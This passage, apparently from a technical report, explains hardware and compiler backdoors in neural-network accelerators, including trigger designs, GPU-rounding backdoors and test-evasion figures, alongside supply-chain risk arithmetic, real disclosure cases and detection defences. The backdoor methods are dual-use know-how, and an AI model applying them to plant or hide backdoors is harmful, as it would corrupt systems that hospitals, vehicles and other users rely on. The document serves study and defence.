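A model can also change when software prepares it for a particular device. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally until a compiler (a program that converts a model into instructions for the hardware) processes them. In tests with six models and three compilers, the compiled versions gave the attacker's label for every image containing the trigger. Nobody had tampered with the chip, but a scan of the original file would still have missed the backdoor.

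HAMLOCK's study excludes GPUs and CPUs, but *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) showed that an unaltered GPU can determine whether a backdoor works. Computers round the results of floating-point additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. In one calculation with a correct answer of 1, an Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. The researchers altered models so that two labels almost tied for one chosen image, and the rounding difference determined which label the model chose.

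The researchers tested three image classifiers on five Nvidia GPU configurations. The attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts on average, except between two configurations that gave identical results for one of the classifiers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. A company could therefore test a suspicious image on its development machine and get the right answer while its production system continued to get it wrong.

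Unlike HAMLOCK, this attack targets particular images, and it became unreliable when it targeted more than four. It is also much easier to remove. After one step of further training on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked.

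## Why one shared component can expose many devices

Most published experiments altered one accelerator running one network. But suppliers usually sell the same component to many customers, so a Trojan in that component would reach every product that contains it. Whether an attacker could use the Trojan in all of those products depends on what else they have in common.

### How one design reaches many products

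Companies buy finished circuit designs so they don't have to develop and test their own. One processor can contain blocks from different suppliers, some of whom the buyer may never deal with directly (Help Net Security, *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, 2026).

An accelerator core may go into chips from several companies. A memory controller can end up in a wider range of chips, because chips that don't run neural networks need one too. Even companies that don't share circuits often use the same design tool to produce their netlists, or the same foundry to make their chips.

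The DPU, the Xilinx core in which Warnecke and colleagues hid their dormant Trojan, is a documented example. Customers can build it in different sizes from the same source files. The B512 version performs up to 512 operations per clock cycle and the B1024 up to 1,024. The researchers altered the largest version, the B4096. A small camera and a car could therefore contain different circuits built from the same files. A Trojan in those files could end up in both, although the attacker would have to adapt it because the width of the core's memory lines varies between versions.

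Buyers often can't inspect what they receive. Xilinx, for example, supplies the DPU encrypted. Other vendors deliver a core as a netlist, but to find a Trojan in it, the buyer would still have to look for a few unlabelled cells among tens of thousands, without knowing whether they exist.

Finished accelerators can be used just as widely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles among the products that use the company's GPUs. These products contain different GPU models, so an alteration to one model would not affect all of them, but an altered circuit that Nvidia reused in several models would affect more.

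### Ten products with a 1% risk each

Suppose ten products each use a component that has a 1% chance of containing a Trojan. If the components come from ten unrelated suppliers, the chance that at least one product contains a Trojan is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and the chance that all ten do is 0.01^10, which is negligible. If all ten products use the same component, there is a 1% chance that all of them contain the Trojan and a 99% chance that none do.

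| | Ten separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| No product contains a Trojan | 90.4% | 99% |
| At least one does | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least two do | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten do | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |
| Expected number of products with a Trojan | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each component is equally likely to contain a Trojan, the expected number of affected products is the same whether they share one component or use separate ones. Sharing makes it less likely that any product has a Trojan, but if the shared component contains one, every product that uses it is affected.

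A company that sells only one of the ten products faces a 1% risk whether or not the component is shared. Sharing matters more to someone who depends on several of the products, such as a hospital or an army. It also weakens backups. If a car has two accelerators that check each other's answers, the chance that both contain a Trojan is 1 in 10,000 with separate components and 1 in 100 with a shared one.

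Sharing a component also lowers an attacker's cost per product. If corrupting a supplier costs $5 million, the cost per product is $5 million when each product has a separate component and $500,000 when ten products share one. The lower cost might attract attackers who would otherwise not bother. Reuse alone does not raise the expected number of affected products, but if the extra attention from attackers raised the chance of a Trojan from 1% to 3%, that number would rise from 0.1 to 0.3.

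Real products are rarely as independent as the middle column assumes. Suppose half of each product's risk comes from its own core and half from a design tool that all ten companies use. The chance that at least one product contains a Trojan is then about 5.4%, and the chance that all ten do is about 0.5%. A company that buys an unusual core to avoid sharing a supplier may still use the same design tool as the others.

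### One audit for every customer

Reuse gives defenders a similar advantage. If a thorough audit of a core costs $1 million, ten companies with separate cores would spend $10 million in total, while ten companies sharing a core could pay $100,000 each. An audit that finds half of all Trojans would cut the expected number of affected products from 0.1 to 0.05. If no company would pay $1 million alone, the separate cores would go unaudited and the expected number would stay at 0.1, so sharing could make the ten products safer on average.

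An audit only works if the auditor can read the design, which a vendor may refuse to allow. Customers also need a way to confirm that the core they receive is the one the auditor examined, and each new version needs another check. Because every customer benefits from an audit regardless of who pays for it, each has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

Easier design checks would help. Help Net Security describes VeriChat, an AI assistant from the University of Florida that checks a design file. In a demonstration, it found a Trojan that the researchers themselves had planted in a small encryption circuit.

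### What limits an attacker's reach

A product can contain a Trojan that the attacker cannot use. The attacks covered so far differ greatly in what they would need to work in a second product.

| Attack | What the second product must have |
|---|---|
| Clements and Lao's altered neurons | The same fixed model, and the same input |
| Replaced weights in the DPU | A backdoor computed for its own model and loaded onto the device |
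| HAMLOCK | A model with the tuned neurons, and a chip with the matching circuits |
| Zeroed results in the memory controller | A network that ends in a large fully connected layer, and an image with the trigger |
| Raised score in the last layer | An accelerator built with the same altered design tool |

A targeted backdoor is the hardest to spread because the attacker has to compute it separately for each model. A Trojan with enough memory for one model's backdoor might also be too small for another's. Even two products that use the same model may store its weights at different addresses, which would defeat a Trojan that finds weights by address, like the one in the DPU.

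Access to devices also limits the attack. If a million cars contain an altered core and loading the backdoor takes a workshop visit, attacking 1,000 cars takes 1,000 visits. A remote update could reach many more at once, but the attacker would have to compromise the update system as well. Later updates could break the attack by replacing the model or moving its weights.

A Trojan in many devices also has more chances to be detected. Hu and colleagues' fractal trigger, when it used one reference patch, activated by accident on 0.02% of ordinary photographs. At that rate, a camera that processes 10,000 images a day would have about two accidental activations a day. A million such cameras would have about two million, and someone might well investigate. The version with two reference patches had none in tests, but the tests covered far fewer images than a million cameras would process in a day.

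### What extends it

Trojans that only reduce accuracy can spread much more easily. The memory-controller Trojan and the altered last layer do not depend on the trained weights, so a supplier could sell one design to many customers without knowing which models they run.

Common pretrained models could also extend the reach of targeted backdoors. Smith and Ingram note that developers often build on models from public repositories. An attacker could download a popular one and study it before any product based on it goes on sale. They also report that security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the repository Hugging Face in early 2024, and were still finding some a year later. These models contained ordinary malware that ran when someone opened the file and did not involve chips, but they show that attackers already use shared models to reach many victims.

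It is uncertain how well one backdoor would work across products that share a pretrained model. Warnecke and colleagues changed only the last layer, and a company that adapts a model to its own set of labels normally replaces that layer. Their backdoors survived further training, but in those tests the labels stayed the same. HAMLOCK's tuned neurons can be in earlier layers, which companies are more likely to keep.

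### Flaws, test features and Trojans

Two well-known cases fit Amgain and colleagues' description of documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure-boot modules, but neither is a proven Trojan.

People use "backdoor" to mean a flaw, a debug or test feature, or a Trojan. A flaw is a mistake that an attacker can exploit. A debug or test feature is a circuit that the manufacturer included on purpose, and it becomes dangerous if outsiders can use it. Proving that a circuit is a Trojan requires evidence of malicious intent as well as evidence that the circuit exists. Some public accusations come with no technical evidence.

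### A hidden key in a military FPGA

*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) examines the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Microsemi sold for military and industrial systems. According to the manufacturer's documentation, nobody could read the configuration back from a programmed chip.

The researchers sent undocumented commands through the chip's test interface and measured tiny variations in its electrical activity as it responded. From these measurements they extracted a secret key that gave them access to the stored configuration. An attacker with the key could copy the design, reprogram it with a Trojan or permanently damage the chip. The attacker could also alter any accelerator on the FPGA.

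The access circuit is part of the silicon, so every chip of the same design has it and no software update can remove it. Skorobogatov and Woods warned that someone who knew the key could write a worm that searched a network for these chips and reprogrammed them.

They called the circuit a deliberately inserted backdoor. They accepted that manufacturers often leave undocumented test commands in chips, but argued that such commands should not bypass the customer's security settings the way this one did.

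Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reports. The company acknowledged an internal test facility but said it was disabled in all shipped devices and, in a chip the customer had programmed, could be opened only with the customer's own passcode, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* adds that the company could not verify the findings because the researchers had not been in contact.

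Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, a page last updated in 2013, that Microsemi had since reviewed the findings and confirmed that the circuit was the factory test interface. The two sides therefore seem to agree on the circuit's purpose. They disagreed about whether an outsider could get in without the customer's passcode. The paper's evidence on that point is strong, because the researchers extracted the customer's passcode and the backdoor key as separate keys.

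Someone at the manufacturer must have designed the circuit deliberately, but it was probably an inadequately protected test feature rather than sabotage. When a draft of the paper leaked in May 2012, some websites reported that China had put a backdoor in American chips. Skorobogatov said he had never claimed this.

The number of exposed systems is uncertain. In a letter to government officials, Skorobogatov wrote that an attacker could target millions of systems, including weapons and nuclear power plants. He gave no source for the figure, and he also asked for more research funding in the letter.

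Microchip, which later bought Microsemi, now advertises FPGAs that let customers permanently disable the factory test modes (see Microchip's *Secure FPGAs and SoC FPGAs*).

### One flaw in about 150 Cisco products

Thrangrycat is a clearer example of how a problem in one shared component can affect many devices. Many Cisco routers, switches and firewalls use an FPGA to help check that they start only approved software, a process called secure boot. Red Balloon Security's *Thrangrycat* (2019) describes how the company's researchers bypassed this check by modifying the FPGA's bitstream. Puschner and colleagues describe the same pin-setting attack, and *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, by Kataria, Housley and colleagues, presents the techniques behind it.

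Cisco (2019) traced the flaw to a mistake, an improper check in the code that manages updates to the FPGA. Its list of affected products has about 150 entries. According to ChannelBiz, Red Balloon's founder said tens of millions of devices were "potentially affected".

To attack any of these products through the shared component, an attacker first needed administrator rights and access to the device's operating system. Cisco said that an exploit for one hardware platform was unlikely to work on another, although an attacker could reuse some of the research. Red Balloon called the flaw remotely exploitable because an attacker could combine it with another flaw, in Cisco's web interface, but Tenable's *Thrangrycat* notes that exploiting this second flaw also required a login.

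Red Balloon said only a new chip would fully solve the problem, but Cisco released software fixes. Most of these fixes reprogram a low-level component on site, and a failure partway through can leave the device unusable. In its final update, six months after the disclosure, Cisco still listed some fixes as due in December 2019 or January 2020. Cisco knew of no malicious use of the flaw.

The case also supports the argument for shared audits. Red Balloon's demonstration code worked on one router, the ASR 1001-X. After the report, Cisco checked all its products that support hardware-based secure boot, which led to fixes for the whole range. If those products had used 150 unrelated designs, the same research would have helped only the owners of one design.

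### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a GPU designed to comply with US export rules, and to provide supporting documents. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

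Even if that is true, it only shows that Nvidia could build such a feature. The regulator identified no circuit, command or affected device in its statement. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips contain no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). This denial isn't proof either, since outsiders can't inspect the full design.

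The allegation also differs from the attacks in the research literature. A chip that reports its location or stops working is a problem for its owner, but it doesn't change a model's answers.

Both sides had commercial and political interests in the dispute. The summons came about two weeks after the US government allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China. In August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work.

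### Demonstrations, but no confirmed Trojan

As of early December 2026, no hardware Trojan appears to have been publicly confirmed in a deployed AI accelerator. Recent reports concern other weaknesses. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists attacks on GPU memory, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. In the memory attack, University of Toronto researchers used fault injection on an unaltered chip to flip a single bit, which reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

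A demonstration by the security company Eclypsium in October 2026 came closer to the effect of a Trojan. Eclypsium changed a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the attack took less than a minute. The attacker needed access to another component, either a small computer for managing servers remotely or a data processing unit (DPU), which helps to run a data centre and is unrelated to the Xilinx DPU core. Certain security settings also had to be off. Nvidia said that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protection can block the attack.

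The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that accelerators are free of Trojans, because few buyers can look for them. It also means that estimates of how often suppliers plant Trojans, including the 1% in the example, are not based on data.

### How governments have responded

Warnecke and colleagues interpret the European Chips Act and the US CHIPS and Science Act, which aim to bring more chip manufacturing under domestic control, partly as responses to the difficulty of verifying chips. A domestic foundry is easier to supervise, but it would still manufacture a Trojan that was already in a purchased core or that a design tool had added. If many companies moved to the same domestic foundry, they would still share one point of failure.

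The US Chip Security Act is instead meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. It was introduced in May 2025, and Chinese regulators referred to such proposals when they summoned Nvidia. The bill would require some way to verify where exported chips are. This would not necessarily mean changing the chips, because the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) also allows periodic inspections.

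Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the tracking measures were feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He said they never put this in writing. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use its own location technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A few days later, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

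If manufacturers built a publicly known tracking feature into their chips, it would not be a Trojan, but a flaw in this shared component could affect every chip that has it. NVIDIA makes a similar argument against mandatory kill switches, calling them single points of failure. The argument is weaker for tracking, because an attacker who took over a mechanism that only reports a chip's location could learn or fake that location but could not use it to turn the chip off.

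## What detection and prevention can do

The checks a defender can run depend on what the defender can examine. A chip designer may have the source code of a purchased core or only its netlist. A camera maker usually has finished chips, and a customer who rents computing power sees only inputs and outputs.

| What the defender has | Possible checks | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source design | Formal proofs, simulation, review by people or AI | Changes by design tools or the foundry |
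| Netlist or bitstream | Search for unused logic, comparison with the source | Changes during programming or manufacture |
| Finished chip | Power measurements, microscope images | Trojans already in the design |
| Inputs and outputs only | Test inputs, comparison with a software copy | Triggers that no test contains |

### The golden-model problem

The simplest check is to compare a suspect circuit with a golden model, a version known to be free of Trojans. This can reveal changes a foundry made to a customer's layout, but if a vendor built a Trojan into a core from the start, there is no clean version to compare it with.

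There may be no clean copy of a neural-network accelerator's circuit, but its owner can partly substitute the trained model, which determines what the circuit should output for each input. According to Ahmed and colleagues, FINN, a tool that turns trained networks into FPGA accelerators, compares outputs with a reference of this kind at selected steps of the build. This can reveal wrong outputs, but only for the inputs tested.

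Defenders without a golden model can instead check that a circuit obeys certain rules, or search it for features that Trojans tend to have.

### Proving rules about a network circuit

A defender who has the source design can use formal verification. Software either proves that the circuit obeys a rule for every possible input or finds a case that breaks it, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger.

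Chen and colleagues tested this on their circuit for recognising MNIST digits, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Their five Trojans activate a preset number of clock cycles after a particular sequence of inputs, and then affect every image. Four feed wrong data into the convolution, and the fifth copies the network's weights to the chip's output.

| Active Trojan | Accuracy |
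|---|---|
| None | 99.64% |
| Replaces one pixel input | 96.96% |
| Replaces five pixel inputs | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine pixel inputs | 11.4% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights | 99.64% |

The researchers ran random images through a simulation of the circuit for seven days, and none activated a Trojan. They then wrote two rules about how data may move. Data entering the convolution must come from the chip's memory, and weights must not reach the output without passing through the convolution. A commercial verification tool found a path that broke these rules in each of the five altered circuits, taking 0.3 seconds on average.

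This was a favourable test, because the circuit was small and the researchers wrote the rules knowing which Trojans they had planted. A real defender has to think of the right rule without that knowledge. The rule about memory might also expose the Xilinx DPU Trojan, which supplies weights from its own store, if Xilinx let someone check the unencrypted source. It would miss HAMLOCK, whose circuit alters the final scores without bringing in data from elsewhere. To catch HAMLOCK, a defender could require the final scores to equal the weighted sums in the specification.

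*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) compares a design with itself. It applies to accelerators whose answers depend only on the current input. The software tries to prove that two copies of the circuit with different histories respond identically to the same input. A Trojan that counts predictions would make the proof fail, because one copy could have reached the triggering count when the other had not. The method covers trigger sequences of any length.

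However, if the trigger is a pattern in the current image, both copies would react to it the same way. The paper also leaves special-purpose processors to future work, so it may not cover accelerators that run a program, such as the DPU.

### AI-assisted verification of NVDLA

Experts need a lot of time to write such rules and tests, and researchers have begun to use large language models for this work. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) review these efforts and try the approach on one module of NVDLA, an accelerator whose source code Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to the accelerator's other units. An automated workflow based on language models listed what needed protection, matched it to known types of weakness, and wrote a test plan and the code to run it.

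In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests to other units without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining request was for an address that belongs to no unit. Each request has 50 bits for the address, the data and the type of operation, but none for the sender's privileges. An unauthorised program that could reach this module might expose or redirect weights and results in memory.

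The workflow found a missing check, not a Trojan, and the gap may be harmless if another part of the chip filters requests first. A deliberately hidden circuit could be much harder to find. Hasan and colleagues also caution that simulation or formal proof must back up a language model's output.

### Finding a Trojan through its LUTs

A defender with only a netlist can look for logic that almost never does anything, since a Trojan's trigger circuit is usually idle. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, do this one LUT at a time. (They are a different group from the Hu and colleagues who designed the memory-controller Trojan.)

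The researchers first convert a purchased core into an FPGA netlist and simulate it with random inputs. Software records which signals never change and which entries of each lookup table the inputs never select. They run the simulation until both lists stop shrinking.

One test circuit encrypts messages with AES and contains a Trojan that leaks the key when the circuit receives one particular 128-bit message. A random message has a 1 in 2^128 chance of triggering it. In the circuit's top module, 499 signals had not changed after 10 clock cycles. After 400 cycles, only the trigger signal still had not changed.

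A formal solver then tries to prove that the suspicious signal is always 0. If it isn't, the solver returns a counterexample in which the signal becomes 1. In this test, the first two counterexamples gave only other internal signals, so the researchers repeated the check for each of those, and the third counterexample gave the secret message.

Some Trojans contain no idle signal. In another AES circuit, two signals each change frequently but are never both 1 in normal operation. The attacker runs the chip too fast, which causes a timing error that sets both to 1, and the circuit then outputs the key in place of the encrypted message. A search for idle signals misses this Trojan, and so does a functional test, because the circuit meets its specification at normal speed.

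Hu and colleagues found this Trojan because 128 of the LUTs had entries that no input reached. Each of these LUTs has 16 entries, but the simulation selected only 12. The other four apply when both signals are 1. The solver confirmed that this can't happen in normal operation, yet the LUTs store a different output for it.

The same coverage test would flag the cell in *Malicious LUT*, which has only two reachable entries, if the defender checks a netlist that contains the cell.

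### Disabling the suspicious entries

On an FPGA, the defender can also change the suspicious LUTs. Hu and colleagues keep each stored bit that the simulation reached and flip the rest:

new bit = old bit, if the simulation reached the entry

new bit = 1 − old bit, if it did not

In the first AES circuit, this kept the trigger signal at 0 even when the secret message arrived, and the encrypted output stayed correct.

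For the second circuit, flipping the bits appears to be the wrong repair. The table follows from the stored values given in the paper.

| The two trigger signals | Reached in simulation? | Original output | Output after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is 0 | Yes | Encrypted bit | Encrypted bit |
| Both are 1 | No | Key bit | Opposite of the key bit |

An attacker could invert the output and still read the key. It would be safer to set the four unreachable entries so the LUT always outputs the encrypted bit.

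### Results and limits of the LUT search

The method found the Trojan in all 27 test circuits, none of which was a neural network. Fifteen were circuits for AES encryption, five for RSA encryption, and seven for serial ports.

The amount of manual work left varied widely. In the AES circuit with two busy trigger signals, all 128 suspicious LUTs belonged to the Trojan. A similar Trojan in an RSA circuit used only one LUT, and the search returned 1,113 suspects after more than 400,000 clock cycles. Of these, 1,024 shared a reset signal that stayed constant after the start, and 88 had undriven inputs. The researchers had to examine the netlist to rule them out.

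The method could produce many more false alarms on an accelerator. In two modules of another RSA circuit, it flagged harmless logic that handles overflow, and accelerators have overflow logic too. A network built from lookup tables, such as NullaNet, may also contain many entries that ordinary inputs never reach, and the method could flag those as well.

Some Trojans would also escape detection. Odetola and colleagues' input-interception Trojan responds to some ordinary images, so a simulation with realistic images would show its trigger signal changing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a Trojan whose trigger signals go to entirely different LUTs. The method also excludes Trojans that are always active, which they expect routine tests to catch.

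Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, consider existing detection methods impractical for modern chips because these can have tens of billions of gates. They convert a netlist into a network of simple AND gates and train a model to recognise connections that don't fit the surrounding circuit. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of connections, and in their tests on large designs, their method clearly separated the Trojan parts from the rest. Hu and colleagues warn that learned detectors in general can miss kinds of Trojan that their training data did not cover.

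A defender who can read a bitstream can recover the netlist from it and run similar checks, but an attack like *Malicious Routing* connects the Trojan only after those checks.

### Measuring and photographing finished chips

A Trojan's extra circuitry uses power, so a tester can look for it by measuring a finished chip's power use. Lee and colleagues explain that many of these methods need a golden chip for comparison because the power use of a complex chip is hard to predict accurately. Normal differences between chips can also hide a small Trojan, as Amgain and colleagues argue for HAMLOCK.

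In an invented example, clean chips typically differ from the average by 5%, and a Trojan adds 0.05%. Repeated measurements of one chip average out the instrument's errors but not the differences between chips. The tester could compare the average of a suspect group with that of a clean group, but would need about 80,000 chips in each for the Trojan's effect to be twice the typical random error in the comparison. If the core's vendor planted the Trojan, there is no clean group. Comparing regions of the same chip, as in *Self-Referencing*, avoids much of the variation between chips. Lee and colleagues also cite work that combines detailed sensor images with machine learning and needs no golden chip.

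Microscope images show the circuit directly. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues used small layout changes as stand-ins for Trojans. They found all the changes in three of the four chips, but Electronics For You reports 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dirt could obscure a whole row of cells, and many current AI chips have much smaller features.

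Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so a laboratory can examine only a sample. Examining one chip is enough if the Trojan is in every chip, but if it is in 1% of a large batch, the laboratory would have to examine 299 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Hu and colleagues estimate that a full analysis of a modern chip with billions of transistors may take years.

Designers can also try to make a layout harder to alter before sending it to the foundry. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams protected layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

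### How many random tests are enough?

A buyer who has only the chip's inputs and outputs can run a large number of tests. If each test activates the Trojan with probability p, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one activation,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Frman and colleagues estimated a probability of 10^−5 for their trigger. Detecting it would therefore take about 300,000 tests, or five minutes at 1,000 images a second.

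This calculation is useful only if p describes the inputs that the tester uses. An attacker can choose a pattern that those inputs never contain. HAMLOCK's trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel square, which in a colour image has 27 brightness values with 256 levels each, or about 10^65 possible patterns. Even if the Trojan accepted any brightness in the correct quarter of the range, a random square would match only once in 4^27 attempts, or about 1.8 × 10^16. For 95% confidence, the tester would need about 5 × 10^16 images, which would take 1.7 million years at the same speed.

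For the dormant Trojan in the DPU, p is zero in any factory test.

Owners can give suppliers sample data with a different distribution from the real data, so that a supplier who uses a rare range of values as the trigger misjudges which values are rare. According to Lee and colleagues, this defence is inexpensive but not foolproof.

### Comparing the chip with a software copy

Activating a Trojan reveals it only if the tester knows that the chip's answer is wrong. To check, the tester can run the same inputs through the model in ordinary software and compare the results. The software must use the same quantized numbers as the chip, because quantization alone changes some answers.

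Comparing a chip's scores with the software's can reveal more than comparing their labels. The backdoored DPU's accuracy barely fell, so nearly all of its labels would match, but its scores should change whenever a neuron connected to an altered weight has a nonzero output. Chips that calculate with integers should match the software exactly if both round in the same way, so once the attacker has loaded the backdoor, a tester might detect it with an ordinary photograph. HAMLOCK's circuit doesn't change the scores until its trigger appears, so the same test wouldn't detect it.

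Running every prediction in software as well would catch wrong answers as they occur, but it would defeat the purpose of the accelerator. Lee and colleagues describe a less demanding idea, a verifiable ASIC that must prove to a trusted verifier that it calculated correctly.

A simplified version shows why checking can take less work than calculating. For one layer, the chip computes y = W · h, where h is the input and W the weights. The verifier picks a list of secret random numbers r and calculates s = r · W once from a trusted copy of the weights. For each prediction, it then checks that

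r · y = s · h

Suppose a layer has inputs 2 and 1. One neuron has weights 3 and −4, and the other has weights 1 and 2, so the correct outputs are 2 and 4. If r is (5, 7), then s is (22, −6), and both sides of the equation equal 38. If a Trojan replaces −4 with −8, the first output becomes −2 and the left side falls to 18, so the check fails.

In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 43 outputs, the chip performs 44,032 multiplications and the verifier performs 1,067. If the random numbers come from a wide enough range, a Trojan without access to r would almost never produce a wrong output that passes. A complete scheme also has to cover the activation functions, and Lee and colleagues note that the scheme adds overhead to the chip. It can't detect Trojans that leak data without changing the output.

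### Duplicating the most vulnerable units

A chip can also check itself while it runs. Sun and colleagues found that a Trojan did the most damage in the unit that picks the final label, in the ReLU6 units and in some of the pooling units. They designed two defences for these units.

The first defence uses three copies of each vulnerable unit and accepts the majority answer, so if one copy contains a Trojan, the other two immediately override its output. Protecting only the vulnerable units made the circuit 6% to 10% larger, whereas protecting every unit this way would have roughly doubled its size.

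The second adds only a few spare units and uses them to check the working units in turn. Two spares repeat a unit's calculation, and if the results disagree, a backup replaces that unit. This increased the area by only 0.2% to 0.4%, but a Trojan can cause errors until the unit it affects is checked. One round of checks on the ReLU6 units takes 52 to 148 clock cycles, depending on the network, which is at most about 1.5 microseconds at 100 million cycles a second.

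The table gives the share of traffic signs that each network misclassified. The MobileNet V2 figures are for the larger version. The attacker can alter one unit and chooses the most damaging one that the defence leaves exposed.

| Network | No attack | Attack without protection | Three copies and a vote | Checks in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 4% | 100% | 11% | 6% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 5% | 100% | 11% | 8% |
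| GhostNet | 4% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The defence with lower overhead did better because it also covers the less important pooling units, which the first leaves unprotected. But its result depends on the Trojan staying active. A Trojan that altered a single value and then stopped could act while the spares were checking another unit.

Both defences assume that someone alters one unit during integration or manufacture. If a vendor put the Trojan in the unit's design, all three copies would give the same wrong answer, and that answer would win the vote. Duplication also doesn't help if the data is already wrong when it reaches the units, as with the replaced weights in the DPU.

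### Changing the order of the weights

The DPU's owner could disrupt that attack by permuting the weights before loading them. A neuron's weighted sum stays the same if its inputs and weights are reordered together, just as 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 equals −4 × 1 + 3 × 2. The owner can therefore reorder the neurons in one layer and make the matching change to the weights of the next. The network still gives the same answers, but the Trojan writes its replacement values over the wrong weights.

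This prevents the intended backdoor but doesn't reveal or remove the Trojan. The misplaced values might also cause some errors. An attacker who could read the new order from the device could compute a new set of replacements. The owner would need to change the order regularly and use a different one on each device, so that a model copied from one car didn't help with an attack on another.

Lee and colleagues describe a related defence that shuffles the input image. Shuffling interferes with triggers that depend on a pattern in a particular place, but not with those that respond to a single value.

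### Logic locking and the wrong key

Logic locking is meant to stop a foundry from copying a design. The designer adds gates that need a secret key, which the foundry never receives. In the simplest form, an extra gate leaves a signal unchanged if its key bit is correct and inverts it if the bit is wrong. Hiding the circuit's function can also make it harder for the foundry to insert a useful Trojan.

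Attackers learned to work out keys with software that solves logic problems. Many newer schemes resist this by making each wrong key cause errors for only a few inputs. In some, a wrong key of k bits affects only one input in 2^k.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this property into an attack in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*. In their scenario, a dishonest foundry makes extra chips, activates them with a carefully chosen wrong key and sells them through unofficial channels. The key makes the network fail on one class of images without any added circuitry. To find such a key, the attacker leaves the real weights unchanged and trains the key as if it were a weight, until the network misclassifies images in the chosen class.

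The researchers simulated the attack on three networks with one locked neuron each, and targeted two classes in turn.

| Network | Images | Change in accuracy on the first target class | Change in accuracy on the second target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | MNIST | −37.4 points | −41.9 points |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | −50.6 points | −65.0 points |
| ResNeXt29 | CIFAR-10 | −69.5 points | −78.6 points |

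In ResNeXt29, the average loss was 74 points for the target class and 1.7 points for the others. The attacker had little control over which wrong label appeared. In a separate test on ResNet18, a key designed to produce a particular label made it only 1.15 points more likely on average.

The wrong key acts as a backdoor only in a loose sense, because the trigger is a whole class of ordinary images. With ten equally common classes, the ResNeXt29 attack would lower overall accuracy by about 9 points, which a buyer with labelled test images would notice. Chips activated with the correct key would be unaffected, so the attack mainly threatens people who buy from unofficial sellers.

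### Open designs and trusted factories

Publishing a design lets outsiders inspect it, as Hasan and colleagues did with NVDLA. Publication helps only if someone competent inspects the design, and Sun and colleagues advise against using open-source designs without checking them thoroughly. A vendor that keeps its source secret has to control access to its files, vet its staff and verify its tools, and its customers have to trust that it did.

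An inspected design would also provide the trustworthy reference needed for imaging. A laboratory could compare a sample of finished chips with a layout that outsiders had examined, which would address tampering by either the vendor or the foundry. Someone would still have to confirm that the design tools had correctly translated the published source into that layout.

Customers who don't trust a foundry can limit what it learns about their design. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the upper layers of wiring, so the first factory never sees the complete circuit. Customers can also leave some blocks of an ASIC reconfigurable and set their function after manufacture. Hu and colleagues list both among existing ways to prevent Trojans, but neither would remove a Trojan already in a purchased core.
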